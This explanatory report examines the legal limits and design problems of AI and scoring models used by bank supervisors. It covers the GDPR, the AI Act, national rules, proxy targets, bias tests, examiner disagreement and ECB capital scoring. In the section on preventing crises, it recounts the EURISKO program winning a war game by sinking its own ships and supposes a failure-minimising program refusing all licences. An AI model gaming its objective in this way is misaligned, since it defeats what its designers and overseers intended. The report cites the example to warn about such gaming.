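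The ECB could also restrict Keller's data-protection rights. Rules that it adopted in September 2021, reproduced by Lexaris (2021), allow such restrictions to safeguard its supervisory work, including fit-and-proper assessments. The law for EU institutions lists access to data among the rights that such rules may restrict, but not the right concerning automated decisions. The ECB could therefore withhold part of an explanation more easily than it could justify a fully automated refusal.

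If an official really decided Keller's case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* gives her no right to an explanation of the model. She can still ask for her data and have it corrected, and the ordinary duty to give reasons applies. The rules could change, because the European Commission has proposed amending both data-protection laws, including their rules on automated decisions. The ECB (2026) gave its opinion on the proposal in March.

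### A bank given a capital add-on

Aldermere could not rely on Article 22, *SCHUFA* or *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* even if a program set its €120 million add-on without human involvement. The add-on also has legal effects, but the GDPR protects only natural persons, and a company's property loans and late returns are not personal data.

Data-protection law has some relevance to decisions about companies. The ECB's 2026 record shows that its decisions on licences, mergers and large shareholdings involve data about managers, shareholders and sometimes their relatives. Suppose the supervisor's tool found Aldermere's controls weak partly because it rated the bank's chief risk officer poorly. She could ask to see the rating and correct errors in the data behind it. If she lost her job because of the rating, she might also invoke Article 22. But these rights belong to her, and the bank can't use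 them to challenge its capital requirement.

The person and the company are harder to separate in a small firm. If a supervisor refuses a licence to a payment company because a model gave its founder and only shareholder a low score for reliability, the refusal may significantly affect the founder as well as the company. A self-employed financial adviser who applies in her own name has an even clearer case. Two people with the same business can have different rights because one of them set up a company.

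### Does the AI Act cover supervisors' tools?

The EU's AI Act applies to public authorities that use AI, including EU institutions such as the ECB. Its strictest requirements, which include human oversight, record-keeping and data quality, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists most of these systems by purpose. The Act also gives some people a right to an explanation, but only if the system is on that list.

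Annex III does not mention financial supervision. It includes tools that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, but a supervisor setting Aldermere's add-on is not assessing a person's credit. According to one of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, systems provided for by EU law to calculate the capital requirements of banks and insurers should not count as high-risk. The recital may have been written mainly for banks' own models, but it makes it even harder to argue that a supervisor's capital model is covered.

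Keller has a slightly better argument. Annex III includes tools for recruiting or selecting people and evaluating candidates. A supervisor evaluates candidates, but only after a bank has chosen them, and it does not hire anyone, so the entry probably does not apply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also suggests that legislators assumed tools for scoring public permit or licence applications are generally not high-risk. This amending law left the substance of Annex III unchanged, according to Reed Smith, and one of its recitals cites such tools as an example of AI systems, other than high-risk ones, in which bias can arise. The omnibus allows authorities using them to process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A supervisor could use this power to check whether its tool disadvantages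 candidates of a particular ethnic origin.

The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. If a capital model is not high-risk, the Act does not require a person to review its output. In *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, a comparison of eleven legal systems, De Bellis writes that the Act makes fully automated decisions unlawful, but that is too broad for supervisors.

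The Act also bans some uses of AI altogether, and here too it distinguishes people from companies. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A supervisor could not use such a tool to screen Keller for future fraud. But according to a recital, the ban does not affect tools that use suspicious transactions to estimate the likelihood of fraud by companies.

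The high-risk rules were not yet in force in December 2026. The omnibus postponed those for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that the technical standards that firms need in order to comply were late, with only one published by then. Authorities have longer for older systems. For example, a supervisor that starts using a high-risk tool in March 2027 and does not significantly change its design has until 2 August 2030 to comply.

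The right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The omnibus did not postpone that article, but the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk applies only from December 2027, so probably no one can use the right before then.

If a supervisor's tool did count as high-risk, this right would help Keller more than the GDPR does. Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, even if a person makes the final decision, so Keller would not need to prove that the official had merely followed the score. The authority would have to explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision.

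### Germany's rule on discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Because the restriction depends on the kind of decision, not on who is affected, it protects companies as well as individuals. It binds BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, but not the ECB, which follows EU procedure.

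If the law allowed automation, a program could therefore charge a bank a fee fixed by statute. It could not set Aldermere's add-on, because deciding how much capital covers a bank's particular risks requires judgement. Keller's case is less clear, because German courts generally treat a person's reliability as a legal question that they can review in full, so BaFin may have no margin of assessment on that point. Even then, BaFin would need a legal provision that permits an automated refusal.

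The German act also requires an authority to consider relevant information that someone affected by an automated decision provides about the individual case, if the program would miss it. This would help a bank whose property loans carry a state guarantee for which the model has no input. A different provision works against the bank by letting an authority omit reasons for a decision made with automatic equipment if the circumstances don't require them. Omitting them would be difficult to justify for a large capital demand.

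Section 35a applies only when the whole decision is automated, so it doesn't restrict a model that proposes an add-on for an official to approve. Parliament can also depart from it in a more specific statute. According to De Bellis, Estonia similarly allows an authority to issue an order automatically only if a program can verify the conditions for it.

### Britain's 2025 reform

Britain kept the EU's Article 22 after Brexit, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, which took effect in February 2026, lift the general ban on significant automated decisions but still restrict those that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

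For other decisions, an organisation must instead provide safeguards by telling people about the decision and letting them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Under the act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and the extent of profiling is relevant to whether there is any. The rules would therefore still apply if an official only pressed a button.

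These rules bind the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England, which supervises banks through its Prudential Regulation Authority. Under data-protection law alone, either authority could now let a program reject Keller if the authority provided the safeguards and used no sensitive data. A person would look at a rejected candidate's case only after the decision, and only if the candidate asked.

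The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 adds an older protection. It requires at least one person who did not gather the evidence to take part in decisions to refuse approval of a senior manager or to impose a penalty. The regulator must issue the same warning and decision notices before doing either. Parliament wanted to separate investigators from decision-makers, but a program cannot meet this requirement because it is not a person in law. The requirement also protects companies that face fines.

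### The American memorandum

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, and access to credit, employment or essential government services. The memorandum refers to effects on an "individual or entity", so unlike the GDPR, it can cover companies too.

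An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. Those affected should be able to get a human review and appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices. They must stop using tools that do not comply unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

Presidents have often exempted independent regulators from instructions to other agencies, so it is reasonable to ask whether the memorandum binds them. It uses a statutory definition of "agency" that includes independent regulatory agencies, and the same statute names the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) among them. An executive order of February 2025 also extended presidential oversight to independent agencies, exempting the Fed's monetary policy but not its supervision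 of banks.

Financial regulators including the Federal Reserve Board and the SEC have published compliance plans. These plans follow a template from the budget office and cover matters such as who classifies AI tools, how the agency grants waivers and how it shuts down a tool that breaks the rules. They help hold an agency to its own procedures, but a bank can't learn from them how a particular model would treat it.

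It is also uncertain how many supervisory decisions count as high-impact. Refusing a banker permission to work in the industry affects access to employment. A capital add-on is harder to fit into the list, because it makes a bank's business more expensive without denying it a government service. Even if the memorandum applied, a bank would struggle to enforce it in court, because it is an instruction to agencies.

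### The gap for companies

A bank that must raise €120 million because of a supervisor's score has no right under EU data-protection law to a faithful explanation of that score, and probably none under the AI Act. Data-protection law gives that right to individuals, such as a person refused a €10 phone contract because of an automated score.

There are reasons to treat companies and individuals differently. In SCHUFA, the CJEU linked Article 22 to the particular risks of profiling people, including discrimination based on ethnic origin, religion or health. A bank has no private life to protect, and it can pay lawyers, talk regularly to its supervisor and respond to a draft decision. But many errors have nothing to do with privacy, and a wrong figure or a missing input can distort a company's score just as easily as a person's.

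The duty to give reasons partly fills the gap. The rulings on the ECB's fines and on banks' contributions to the rescue fund require authorities to disclose their calculation method, so Aldermere could probably get much of the explanation that Keller could. But the duty doesn't clearly require the supervisor to reveal that it used a model. It also gives the bank no right to have a person reconsider the model's output before the decision takes effect.

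French law shows how a country could go further without extending data protection to companies. De Bellis explains that anyone affected by an individual decision made with an algorithm can ask how far the authority relied on the algorithm, which criteria it used and how it weighted them. The right also covers partly automated decisions, and its wording does not exclude companies. There are exceptions for preventing and investigating offences, so a French bank could use the right more easily to question a capital add-on than to find out why a model had selected the bank for a money-laundering inspection.

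## Turning a public-interest mandate into something a model can measure

A supervisor could disclose every criterion and weight in its model without explaining the choice of target, the outcome the model learns to predict. The criteria and weights depend on that choice. Supervisors have a legal duty to keep firms sound and markets fair, but no database records soundness or fairness. Designers therefore set the target to a proxy, meaning a recorded event that they expect to be related to the legal aim. The proxy might be failure within two years for soundness, or a past enforcement case for fairness.

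Both proxies lose information. A two-year target labels a bank as sound if it declines slowly and collapses in the third year, or if the supervisor stepped in and saved it. In the second case, the model learns that the bank's warning signs were harmless. Enforcement records omit undiscovered misconduct and cases that officials dropped because the evidence was hard to get. A model trained on them estimates how likely the authority is to punish a firm, not how likely the firm is to cheat its customers.

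Even bank failure depends partly on what supervisors do. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) shows that American banks typically fail because supervisors close them based on their book equity (assets minus liabilities in the accounts). Supervisors also influence that figure by making troubled banks recognise losses. During the global financial crisis, stricter supervision lowered banks' book equity and made closure more likely and faster. A model trained to predict failure therefore partly learns how strict supervisors were at the time.

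### From "weak bank" to three ratios

An early-warning model for large European banks shows how a broad aim becomes narrower when it is turned into a target for a model. In *Predicting Bank Distress in Europe*, a European Banking Authority staff paper, Malikkidou and Strohbach (2025) used data on 176 banks from 2017 to 2023. Too few large banks fail outright to train a model on, so they looked for weak banks instead. They started from the definition used by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. A bank is weak if its liquidity or solvency is impaired, or soon will be unless it makes improvements in areas such as its finances, business model, risk controls or governance.

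Malikkidou and Strohbach reduced the public-interest mandate to three ratios. They count a bank as distressed if its core capital ratio, its leverage ratio or its liquidity coverage ratio (which compares liquid assets with a month of heavy outflows) crosses a warning threshold. They set the core capital threshold half a percentage point above the total the supervisor requires and recommends, because only about 5% of banks' actual buffers were smaller than that. This threshold produced 166 distress events. Their findings also held under other definitions of distress, but that cannot show how well any of the definitions fits the legal aim.

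Suppose Aldermere's capital requirements and recommendations add up to 11% and it holds 11.8%. The threshold is half a point above the total, at 11.5%, so the bank counts as healthy. If the supervisor raises the requirement by 0.4 points because of weak controls, the threshold rises to 11.9% and Aldermere counts as distressed, even though the bank hasn't changed. Governance can therefore affect the target indirectly, but a badly run bank with plenty of capital still counts as healthy.

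That is a serious omission. Pablo Hernández de Cos, head of the BIS, said that the banks that collapsed in 2023 failed mostly for qualitative reasons, such as poor governance, weak management and unsustainable business models (Roland, 2026, *Early supervisory intervention is key to heading off bank failures*).

Malikkidou and Strohbach describe an earlier British study that trained a model to predict the "high risk" score that supervisors gave some banks between 2006 and 2012. Such a score can reflect governance, but the model learns to reproduce the supervisors' judgments, including their misplaced trust in some banks before the crisis.

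News can also reveal problems that the ratios miss. ECB Banking Supervision's *Cassandra* predicts distress from news coverage, using a sample of 191 banks and 94 distress events. Its stated accuracy of 85% is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms. For example, if 5 banks in 100 get into distress, a program that always predicts "no distress" is 95% accurate.

### What inspection records leave out

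Supervisors try to send their few inspectors where the risks are highest, but Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI for Risk-Based Supervision* that identifying those places is persistently difficult. A model trained on past inspection findings could help, but those findings cover only the firms that inspectors visited and the matters they checked.

A hypothetical supervisor oversees 100 banks with many foreign customers and 100 that are mainly domestic. In each group, 20 banks have serious gaps in their money-laundering controls. Inspectors expect trouble at the international banks, so they visit 50 of those and only 5 domestic ones. They find serious gaps at 10 of the international banks and 1 of the domestic ones.

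If the designers label every bank without a finding as clean, the data will contain 10 failures among 100 international banks and 1 among 100 domestic ones. The model will rate international banks as ten times as risky, although the two groups are equally bad. Suppose the supervisor then sends all 55 of next year's inspections to international banks. Inspectors will find about 11 failing international banks and no failing domestic ones, because they won't visit any. When the designers retrain the model on these results, the gap in ratings will widen, while 19 domestic banks will still have failings that nobody has found.

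The designers could instead use only the banks that inspectors visited. The failure rate is then 20% in both groups, which is correct, but the domestic rate is based on only five visits, too few to rely on. One more finding would have doubled it. If inspectors had picked those five banks because of tip-offs, the rate would probably be too high.

The inspectors' checklist also limits the data. If inspectors checked how banks identify customers but never how banks monitor payments for foreign banks, the records contain no monitoring failures of that kind. The model could then give a low risk score to a bank with perfect identity checks and a large flow of criminal money.

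Bains and colleagues suggest comparing a model's output with inspection results. This exposes false alarms, but it can't reveal problems at firms the model never selects. In the example, the comparison would even reassure the supervisor, because one in five visits finds a serious failing. The supervisor would not learn that visits to domestic banks are just as productive.

Random inspections can reveal this. Suppose the supervisor reserves ten visits a year for domestic banks chosen by lot. If a fifth of domestic banks have failings, the chance of finding none is about 10% in the first year and well under 1% over three years. The US tax authority audits a random sample of returns for a similar purpose, and uses the results to improve how it selects other returns. The drawback is that inspectors visit some firms that show no sign of a problem, which leaves less time for firms that look risky.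 But the supervisor can easily give such a firm a faithful explanation, since it chose the firm by lot.

Designers can also correct old data by weighting it. In the example, an international bank had a one-in-two chance of a visit and a domestic bank had a one-in-twenty chance. Counting each international finding twice and each domestic finding twenty times gives the correct total of 20 failing banks in each group. This works only if inspectors chose banks more or less at random within each group, and it can't account for firms that had no chance of a visit.

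Another remedy is a challenger model, which receives the same inputs as the main model so that staff can compare their results. Bains and colleagues report that FINTRAC, Canada's financial intelligence agency, has been developing one for its anti-money-laundering supervision. When the results for a bank differ, staff have a reason to look more closely. But if both models were trained on the same inspection records, they are likely to miss the same banks.

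### Testing for bias

Bains and colleagues give two examples of bias in supervision: a model may select large institutions disproportionately, or it may under-represent some types of fraud. Large banks file more data and attract more news coverage, so a model has more chances to flag them. Extra attention to them may be justified, because a large bank's failure does more damage. It becomes a problem when the model overlooks small banks that are just as weak.

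They list six tests for bias. Suppose a supervisor oversees 40 large and 160 small banks, and a quarter of each group (10 large and 40 small) is weak. Its model flags 16 large banks, 9 of them weak, and 24 small banks, 20 of them weak.

| Test | What it compares | Large banks | Small banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | Weak banks flagged and missed | 9 and 1 | 20 and 20 |
| | Sound banks flagged and cleared | 7 and 23 | 4 and 116 |
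| Disparate impact | Ratio of the shares flagged (here 0.375) | 40% | 15% |
| Statistical parity difference | Gap between the shares flagged (here 25 points) | 40% | 15% |
| Equality of opportunity | Share of weak banks flagged | 90% | 50% |
| Predictive equality | Share of sound banks flagged | 23% | 3% |
| Calibration | Whether a score means the same risk in both groups (here, share of flagged banks that are weak) | 56% | 83% |

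The model misses half the weak small banks and selects seven sound large ones for inspection. It still looks nearly even-handed if statistical parity means an equal chance of correct classification, as Bains and colleagues describe it, because it classifies 80% of large banks and 85% of small ones correctly. The table uses the more common definition, an equal chance of selection.

A supervisor usually can't satisfy every test. If large banks were weak more often than other banks, even a well-calibrated model would generally make different kinds of errors for the two groups. An authority that mainly protects depositors might care most about the share of weak banks it misses, while a sound bank facing repeated inspections would care more about false alarms.

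Most of these tests also require the supervisor to know which banks are weak, including those the model didn't flag. Without some random inspections, the supervisor would be testing the model against the same skewed records used to train it. For fraud, the supervisor can compare detection rates across types of fraud, but only for types with enough known cases. Fraudsters also change their methods. Bains and colleagues note that a model built six months ago to detect suspicious activity may miss types that appeared in the last three months.

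### When the aims conflict

A model with a single target leaves out the supervisor's other aims. Correia and colleagues found that stricter supervision reduced the cost of bank failures to the American deposit insurer but could also reduce lending. If a model predicts only failure, more capital for Aldermere will tend to look like an improvement, even if local businesses lose their loans. The model also wouldn't measure competition. If a larger rival took over Aldermere, there would be one fewer bank on the list of risky banks, but borrowers would also have one fewer bank to choose from.

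Designers make such trade-offs even when they don't discuss them. Suppose a model puts Aldermere's chance of failure at 8%. If the supervisor considers a missed failure 20 times as harmful as a needless intervention, it should intervene whenever the chance exceeds about 5%. If it considers a missed failure only five times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 17%, and it should not intervene at Aldermere. Designers who only maximise accuracy treat both errors as equally harmful, so the supervisor would intervene only if failure was more likely than not.

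Legislators sometimes rank the aims. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority must put the safety and soundness of firms first when it sets general policy, with competition and, since 2023, international competitiveness and growth as secondary objectives. But a ranking doesn't determine whether the ratio should be 20 or 5. That choice affects every bank, so the officials who answer to parliament for the authority's policy should make it, rather than leave it by default to data scientists or an outside vendor. A supervisor that prefers broad principles to fixed rules, as FINMA does, must make even more of these choices before it can build a model.

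### Can a model learn to prevent crises?

Jon Danielsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada doubt that AI can do the most important part of a supervisor's work, which is macroprudential: preventing and containing crises in the whole financial system. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), they accept that AI suits microprudential work, which covers day-to-day matters such as fraud and risk management. In that work, data are plentiful, rules change slowly and mistakes do little harm.

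Part of the problem is a lack of examples. A typical rich country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in its details. Authorities usually learn too late which data mattered. Before 2008, few people recognised the danger of packaging risky American mortgages into complex securities. If supervisors had recognised it, they would have acted, and the crisis would have taken another form or not happened. Firms also change their behaviour in response to supervision, so old patterns stop holding.

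Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that nobody can specify the aims in advance. "Prevent the failure of important banks" is too abstract to guide a program through a crisis, when political leaders take over and may even change the law, as Switzerland did in 2023 to rescue Credit Suisse. They illustrate the danger of incomplete instructions with EURISKO, a 1980s program that won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships to keep the fleet manoeuvrable, which its instructions did not forbid. A program designed only to minimise bank failures could similarly recommend refusing every new licence.

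Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, add that success at simple tasks will lead authorities to trust AI with harder ones, until they rely on it for the decisions where it is least reliable. They still want authorities to use AI, and propose emergency lending that starts automatically when market indicators reach set levels, because crises may unfold too fast for people to respond. This fits their argument because people would choose the triggers, but those people would still have to decide in advance when a rescue is justified.

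In a later column, *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, Danielsson urges authorities to stop insisting on explainable models. He is writing about private-sector AI, so this doesn't release supervisors from explaining their own decisions. In the 2023 paper, he and Uthemann wrote that the authorities' systems must be able to explain their conclusions.

They may divide the two kinds of work too sharply. Setting Aldermere's add-on is microprudential work, yet it involves a disputed target, skewed inspection data and a trade-off between safety and lending.

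History provides the strongest evidence against Danielsson and Uthemann's pessimism. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2024) studied most American commercial banks from 1865 to 2023. Before failing, banks had rising losses, weakening solvency and a growing dependence on expensive funding, so simple accounting figures predicted failures well. The condition of individual banks also helped to forecast waves of failures. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves trace every crisis to the same three vulnerabilities: high leverage, the scramble for safety under stress, and opacity. The disagreement is therefore about whether such general signs are enough to act on. They are often enough to identify weak banks, but not to predict which market will break down next, or when.

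In *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues used random forests to forecast conditions in three American markets. Their error in estimating how bad conditions could get was up to 27% lower than that of a simple model that extrapolates from past values. Gelos (2025), a senior BIS economist, said in a speech, *Using machine learning to monitor financial markets*, that the method did better for money and currency markets but struggled with US government bonds, particularly at longer horizons.

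Gelos and colleagues built a neural network that forecasts trouble in currency markets about three months ahead. Their proxy for trouble is the gap between the euro's price in yen and the price of buying dollars first and then yen. They trained the network on data up to the end of 2020. It later signalled the banking turmoil of March 2023, although none of its inputs came directly from the banking sector, as Gelos and a colleague explain in an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026). It missed the Covid shock, which began outside the financial system. Its test period of three and a half years contained few episodes of stress, so one success can't establish how reliable it is.

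These results weaken the claim that AI can't anticipate financial stress, but they don't address the objection about aims. A warning about currency markets could prompt a supervisor to check whether banks have enough liquid assets, but it can't determine whether Aldermere should hold more capital or who should bear the cost. The BIS recommends combining such warnings with expert judgement, because crises are too rare and too different from one another for a model to be enough on its own.

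## Treating similar firms alike: scores, judgement and individual assessment

Combining a model's output with expert judgement, as the BIS recommends, can make decisions less consistent if the experts disagree. American bank examinations provide unusually good evidence of how often supervisors disagree, because different supervisors take turns examining the same banks.

### Two supervisors, one bank

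A bank licensed by an American state usually has a state supervisor and a federal one, which take turns examining it. Both rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on the CAMELS scale, named after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this rotation as a natural experiment in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, their sample covered state banks with less than $10 billion of assets from 1996 to 2010. Since the law fixes the timetable, a bank in trouble can't arrange to be examined by the more lenient agency. Comparing ratings of the same bank also controls for lasting differences between banks. The study found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, and that state supervisors partly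 offset this by upgrading more often.

Banks also reported worse loans and higher capital ratios under federal supervision. An earlier draft (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) found more bank failures in states with more lenient supervisors, although a weak local economy could explain both. The draft attributed the leniency partly to the industry's influence over state agencies. The published version instead pointed to the different weights that agencies gave to local economic conditions, and found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient out of self-interest.

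Agarwal, Morais and colleagues found in *Noisy Experts?* (2024) that individual examiners differ too. They studied 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020. For each examination, they predicted the rating from the bank's accounts, its state and the date, then measured how far the examiner's rating was from the prediction.

A single departure from the prediction proves little, because the examiner may have noticed something the accounts don't show, such as a reckless chief executive. But examiners rotate among the banks in a state more or less at random, so no examiner should meet many more reckless chief executives than the others do. If an examiner is harsher than predicted at bank after bank, the difference probably comes from the examiner.

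The study estimates that a healthy bank that would otherwise get a 2 has a 4.2% chance per examination of getting an unsatisfactory 3 or worse because of who leads the examination. Another 5% of such banks get a 1 for the same reason. These errors don't cancel out, because unneeded scrutiny of one bank doesn't make up for missed scrutiny of another. When a bank was rated one point worse only because its examiner was tough, its capital ratio rose within a year by about 24% of the typical ratio, and its lending grew much more slowly. The effects lasted up to three years.

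Much of the disagreement comes from how examiners combine the six components. On average, they give about half the weight to management, the most subjective component, but the weights vary by examiner. Suppose two examiners both rate a bank 3 for management and 2 for everything else. If one gives management 60% of the weight, the average is 2.6, which rounds to 3, an unsatisfactory rating. If the other gives it 20%, the average is 2.2, which rounds to 2, a healthy rating.

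Giving management a heavy weight can be justified. Silicon Valley Bank had these same component ratings before it collapsed in 2023, and its examiners rated it 3 overall.

### Measuring agreement

A supervisor can check its own consistency by having two teams rate the same banks independently. Suppose they rate 100 banks as follows:

| | Second team: adequate | Second team: weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
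| First team: adequate | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| First team: weak | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The teams agree on 75 banks, so their agreement is 0.75. They would often agree even if they assigned their ratings at random, because both rate most banks adequate. They would agree on "adequate" for 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the banks and on "weak" for 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, so chance agreement is 0.60.

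**Cohen's kappa** measures how much better than chance the teams did, as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

kappa = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low figure in this example reflects a real problem, because the two teams agreed on only 15 of the 40 banks that at least one of them called weak. With 100 banks, kappa is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.59, so the supervisor shouldn't read much into a small change from year to year.

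In the United States, state and federal agencies sometimes examine a bank at the same time and write separate reports. *Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise* (2025), which discusses a revised version of *Noisy Experts?*, reports that the agencies gave different overall ratings in 28% of these cases. If both agencies used each rating as often as examiners did in the full sample, they would agree by chance about 44% of the time, and kappa would be roughly 0.5. Joint examinations are unusual, so the true figure may differ.

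Kappa can mislead when nearly all banks get the same rating. Suppose two teams rate the same 100 banks. Both call 91 adequate and one weak, but they disagree on the other eight, with each team calling four of them weak. They agree on 92% of banks, but kappa is only 0.16. A supervisor should therefore also look at the full table of the two teams' ratings. For a scale with more than two grades, weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 1 and 4 as more serious than one between 2 and 3.

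None of these measures shows which team is right. A fixed formula run twice on the same data has a kappa of 1 even if it overrates every bank.

### How the ECB scores a bank

The ECB tries to limit disagreement without removing judgement. Every year it assesses each large euro-area bank through the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP). National authorities follow the same EU guidelines, so we assume that Aldermere's supervisor uses the ECB's method.

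The review covers four elements: the business model, governance and risk management, risks to capital, and risks to liquidity and funding. The ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2025* (2025) divides the assessment into three phases.

In the first phase, the team responsible for the bank gathers data and decides which risks matter. In the second, a program compares indicators with fixed thresholds and computes what the ECB calls an anchor score, from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). The program uses figures that all banks must report in the same way, not their internal figures, so that the scores are comparable. Governance is harder to score this way, so the second phase only checks there whether the bank complies with selected requirements.

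In the third phase, the team examines the bank more closely and may move the anchor score. This is constrained judgement, because the team must stay within a set range and document its reasons. The 2025 method does not give the size of the range. An ECB working paper, Bobeică and Oprică's *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*, reports that under the limits the ECB published in 2015, the team could improve a score by one grade or worsen it by two.

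Suppose Aldermere's anchor score for credit risk is 2 because few of its borrowers have missed payments. The team finds that the bank keeps extending loans to property developers who can't repay them. Under the 2015 limits, the team could worsen the score to 3 or 4. If the anchor score were 4, the team could improve it only to 3, however good its reasons, so the limits restrict leniency more than severity.

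The team then combines the four element scores. If Aldermere scores 2 for its business model, 3 for governance, 3 for capital and 2 for liquidity, the starting point is the simple average, 2.5. The team can adjust this as well, because averaging lets ample liquidity offset poor governance, and in practice it may not.

A separate ECB department then compares the proposed results with those of similar banks to find outliers, according to Buch (2025), chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, in *Comments on the paper by Sumit Agarwal, Bernardo Morais, Amit Seru*. This check can catch an unusually harsh team. But an outlier may also be the one bank where the team found a problem, so the department needs to read the team's reasons as well as the score.

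### How much of the score is judgement

Bobeică and Oprică analysed the scores the ECB gave banks between 2016 and 2024. Changes in judgement accounted for 41% of the average improvement in overall scores and 47% of the average deterioration. The true share is higher, because teams also use judgement when they set the element scores that go into the average.

Judgement tends to dampen changes in the overall score. When a bank's business-model score worsens by one grade, the simple average worsens by 0.25, but the team offsets about 0.15 of that on average, so the overall score worsens by only 0.10. Teams treat credit risk more severely. When that score worsens by one grade, they add about 0.11 to the overall score, beyond any effect through the capital element.

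Buch cited an earlier version of this research as evidence that supervisors' discretion reflects shared priorities and is not idiosyncratic. The published paper does find common patterns, but it concludes that most of the judgement is specific to each bank. Its main model explains only about a fifth of the year-to-year changes.

The unexplained part could come from the judgement supervisors are meant to use, for example when a team finds hidden bad loans. It could also be noise like that found by Agarwal and Morais's team in America. Some may come from rounding, since the study drops the plus and minus signs that the ECB attaches to scores. The data can't separate these possibilities, because each bank has only one team. The ECB could learn more by having a second team score a random sample of banks, as in the kappa example.

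### From the score to the capital requirement

The score helps determine the bank's capital add-on, which the ECB calls the Pillar 2 requirement. Until 2020, supervisors based the add-on mainly on the overall score, but without a formula. From 2021, they chose an initial figure from a range that depended on the bank's risk, divided it among the bank's individual risks, challenged each part, and set the final amounts.

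The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, found in its 2023 report *EU supervision of banks' credit risk* that the ECB had not raised requirements in proportion when banks' risks were higher, and had consistently chosen figures at the lower end of the range for riskier banks.

Suppose the range is 1.5% to 2.5% for safer banks and 2.5% to 3.5% for riskier ones. If teams choose the middle of the range for safer banks and the bottom for riskier ones, the requirements are 2% and 2.5%. The difference is half what it would be if they chose the middle for both. Every figure is within its range and similar banks may well get similar results, but the requirements no longer reflect the differences between unlike banks, which consistency also requires.

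Bobeică and Oprică note that capital requirements can't follow scores exactly, because supervisors also deal with risks in other ways. For example, a team might order a bank to repair its controls instead of requiring it to hold more capital. But this would justify a low requirement only if the team had imposed such a measure and it had worked.

The ECB's new method, introduced with the 2026 review, links the capital requirement more directly to individual areas of risk. The results of banks' own capital calculations no longer affect the requirement directly. Supervisors' judgement remains central to scoring the risks, setting capital for particular areas and assessing the bank as a whole, since two risks can be worse together than separately.

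This should make the add-on easier to explain, because the supervisor can link more of it to a particular risk. It is harder to tell whether it makes treatment more equal. According to the ECB, the average requirement for 2026 was about 2.1% of risk-weighted assets. After the first review under the new method, the ECB (2026) announced that capital requirements would stay broadly stable in 2027. The average can stay stable even if requirements for individual banks change a lot, including in ways that create the differences the auditors wanted to see.

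### When uniform treatment is unlawful

A supervisor can also treat firms too uniformly. In September 2020, the EU's General Court ruled on an ECB measure that treated several French banks the same way, in cases including *Société générale v ECB* (T-143/18).

Banks may replace part of the cash they owe to the rescue fund and to deposit protection funds with an irrevocable payment commitment, a binding promise to pay later that is backed by collateral. Paying cash reduces a bank's capital immediately, but a bank that makes a commitment may keep it off its balance sheet, so its capital looks unchanged even though the collateral is tied up and the bank may have to pay. The ECB concluded that this overstated the banks' capital and told them to deduct their commitments in full.

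The court accepted that the ECB had the power to order such a deduction. But the law allows the ECB to use that power only after examining the individual bank and finding that its capital, liquidity and risk management don't adequately cover its risks. The ECB had described a risk that could arise at any bank with these commitments. It had not examined each bank's situation, including anything that might reduce the risk, so the court annulled the deductions.

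Suppose Aldermere and a rival bank have each promised €5 million. Aldermere has plenty of spare liquid assets, while its rival would struggle to pay. Equal treatment in EU law also means not treating different situations alike without a good reason, so the supervisor can't deduct €5 million from both banks just because the same rule applies to everyone. It has to examine the two banks first, and it might still be able to justify both deductions after doing so.

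English courts apply a similar principle to policies in general. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), a government department had a rule of refusing grants for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that each cost less than this. The House of Lords allowed the department to have such a rule, provided it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

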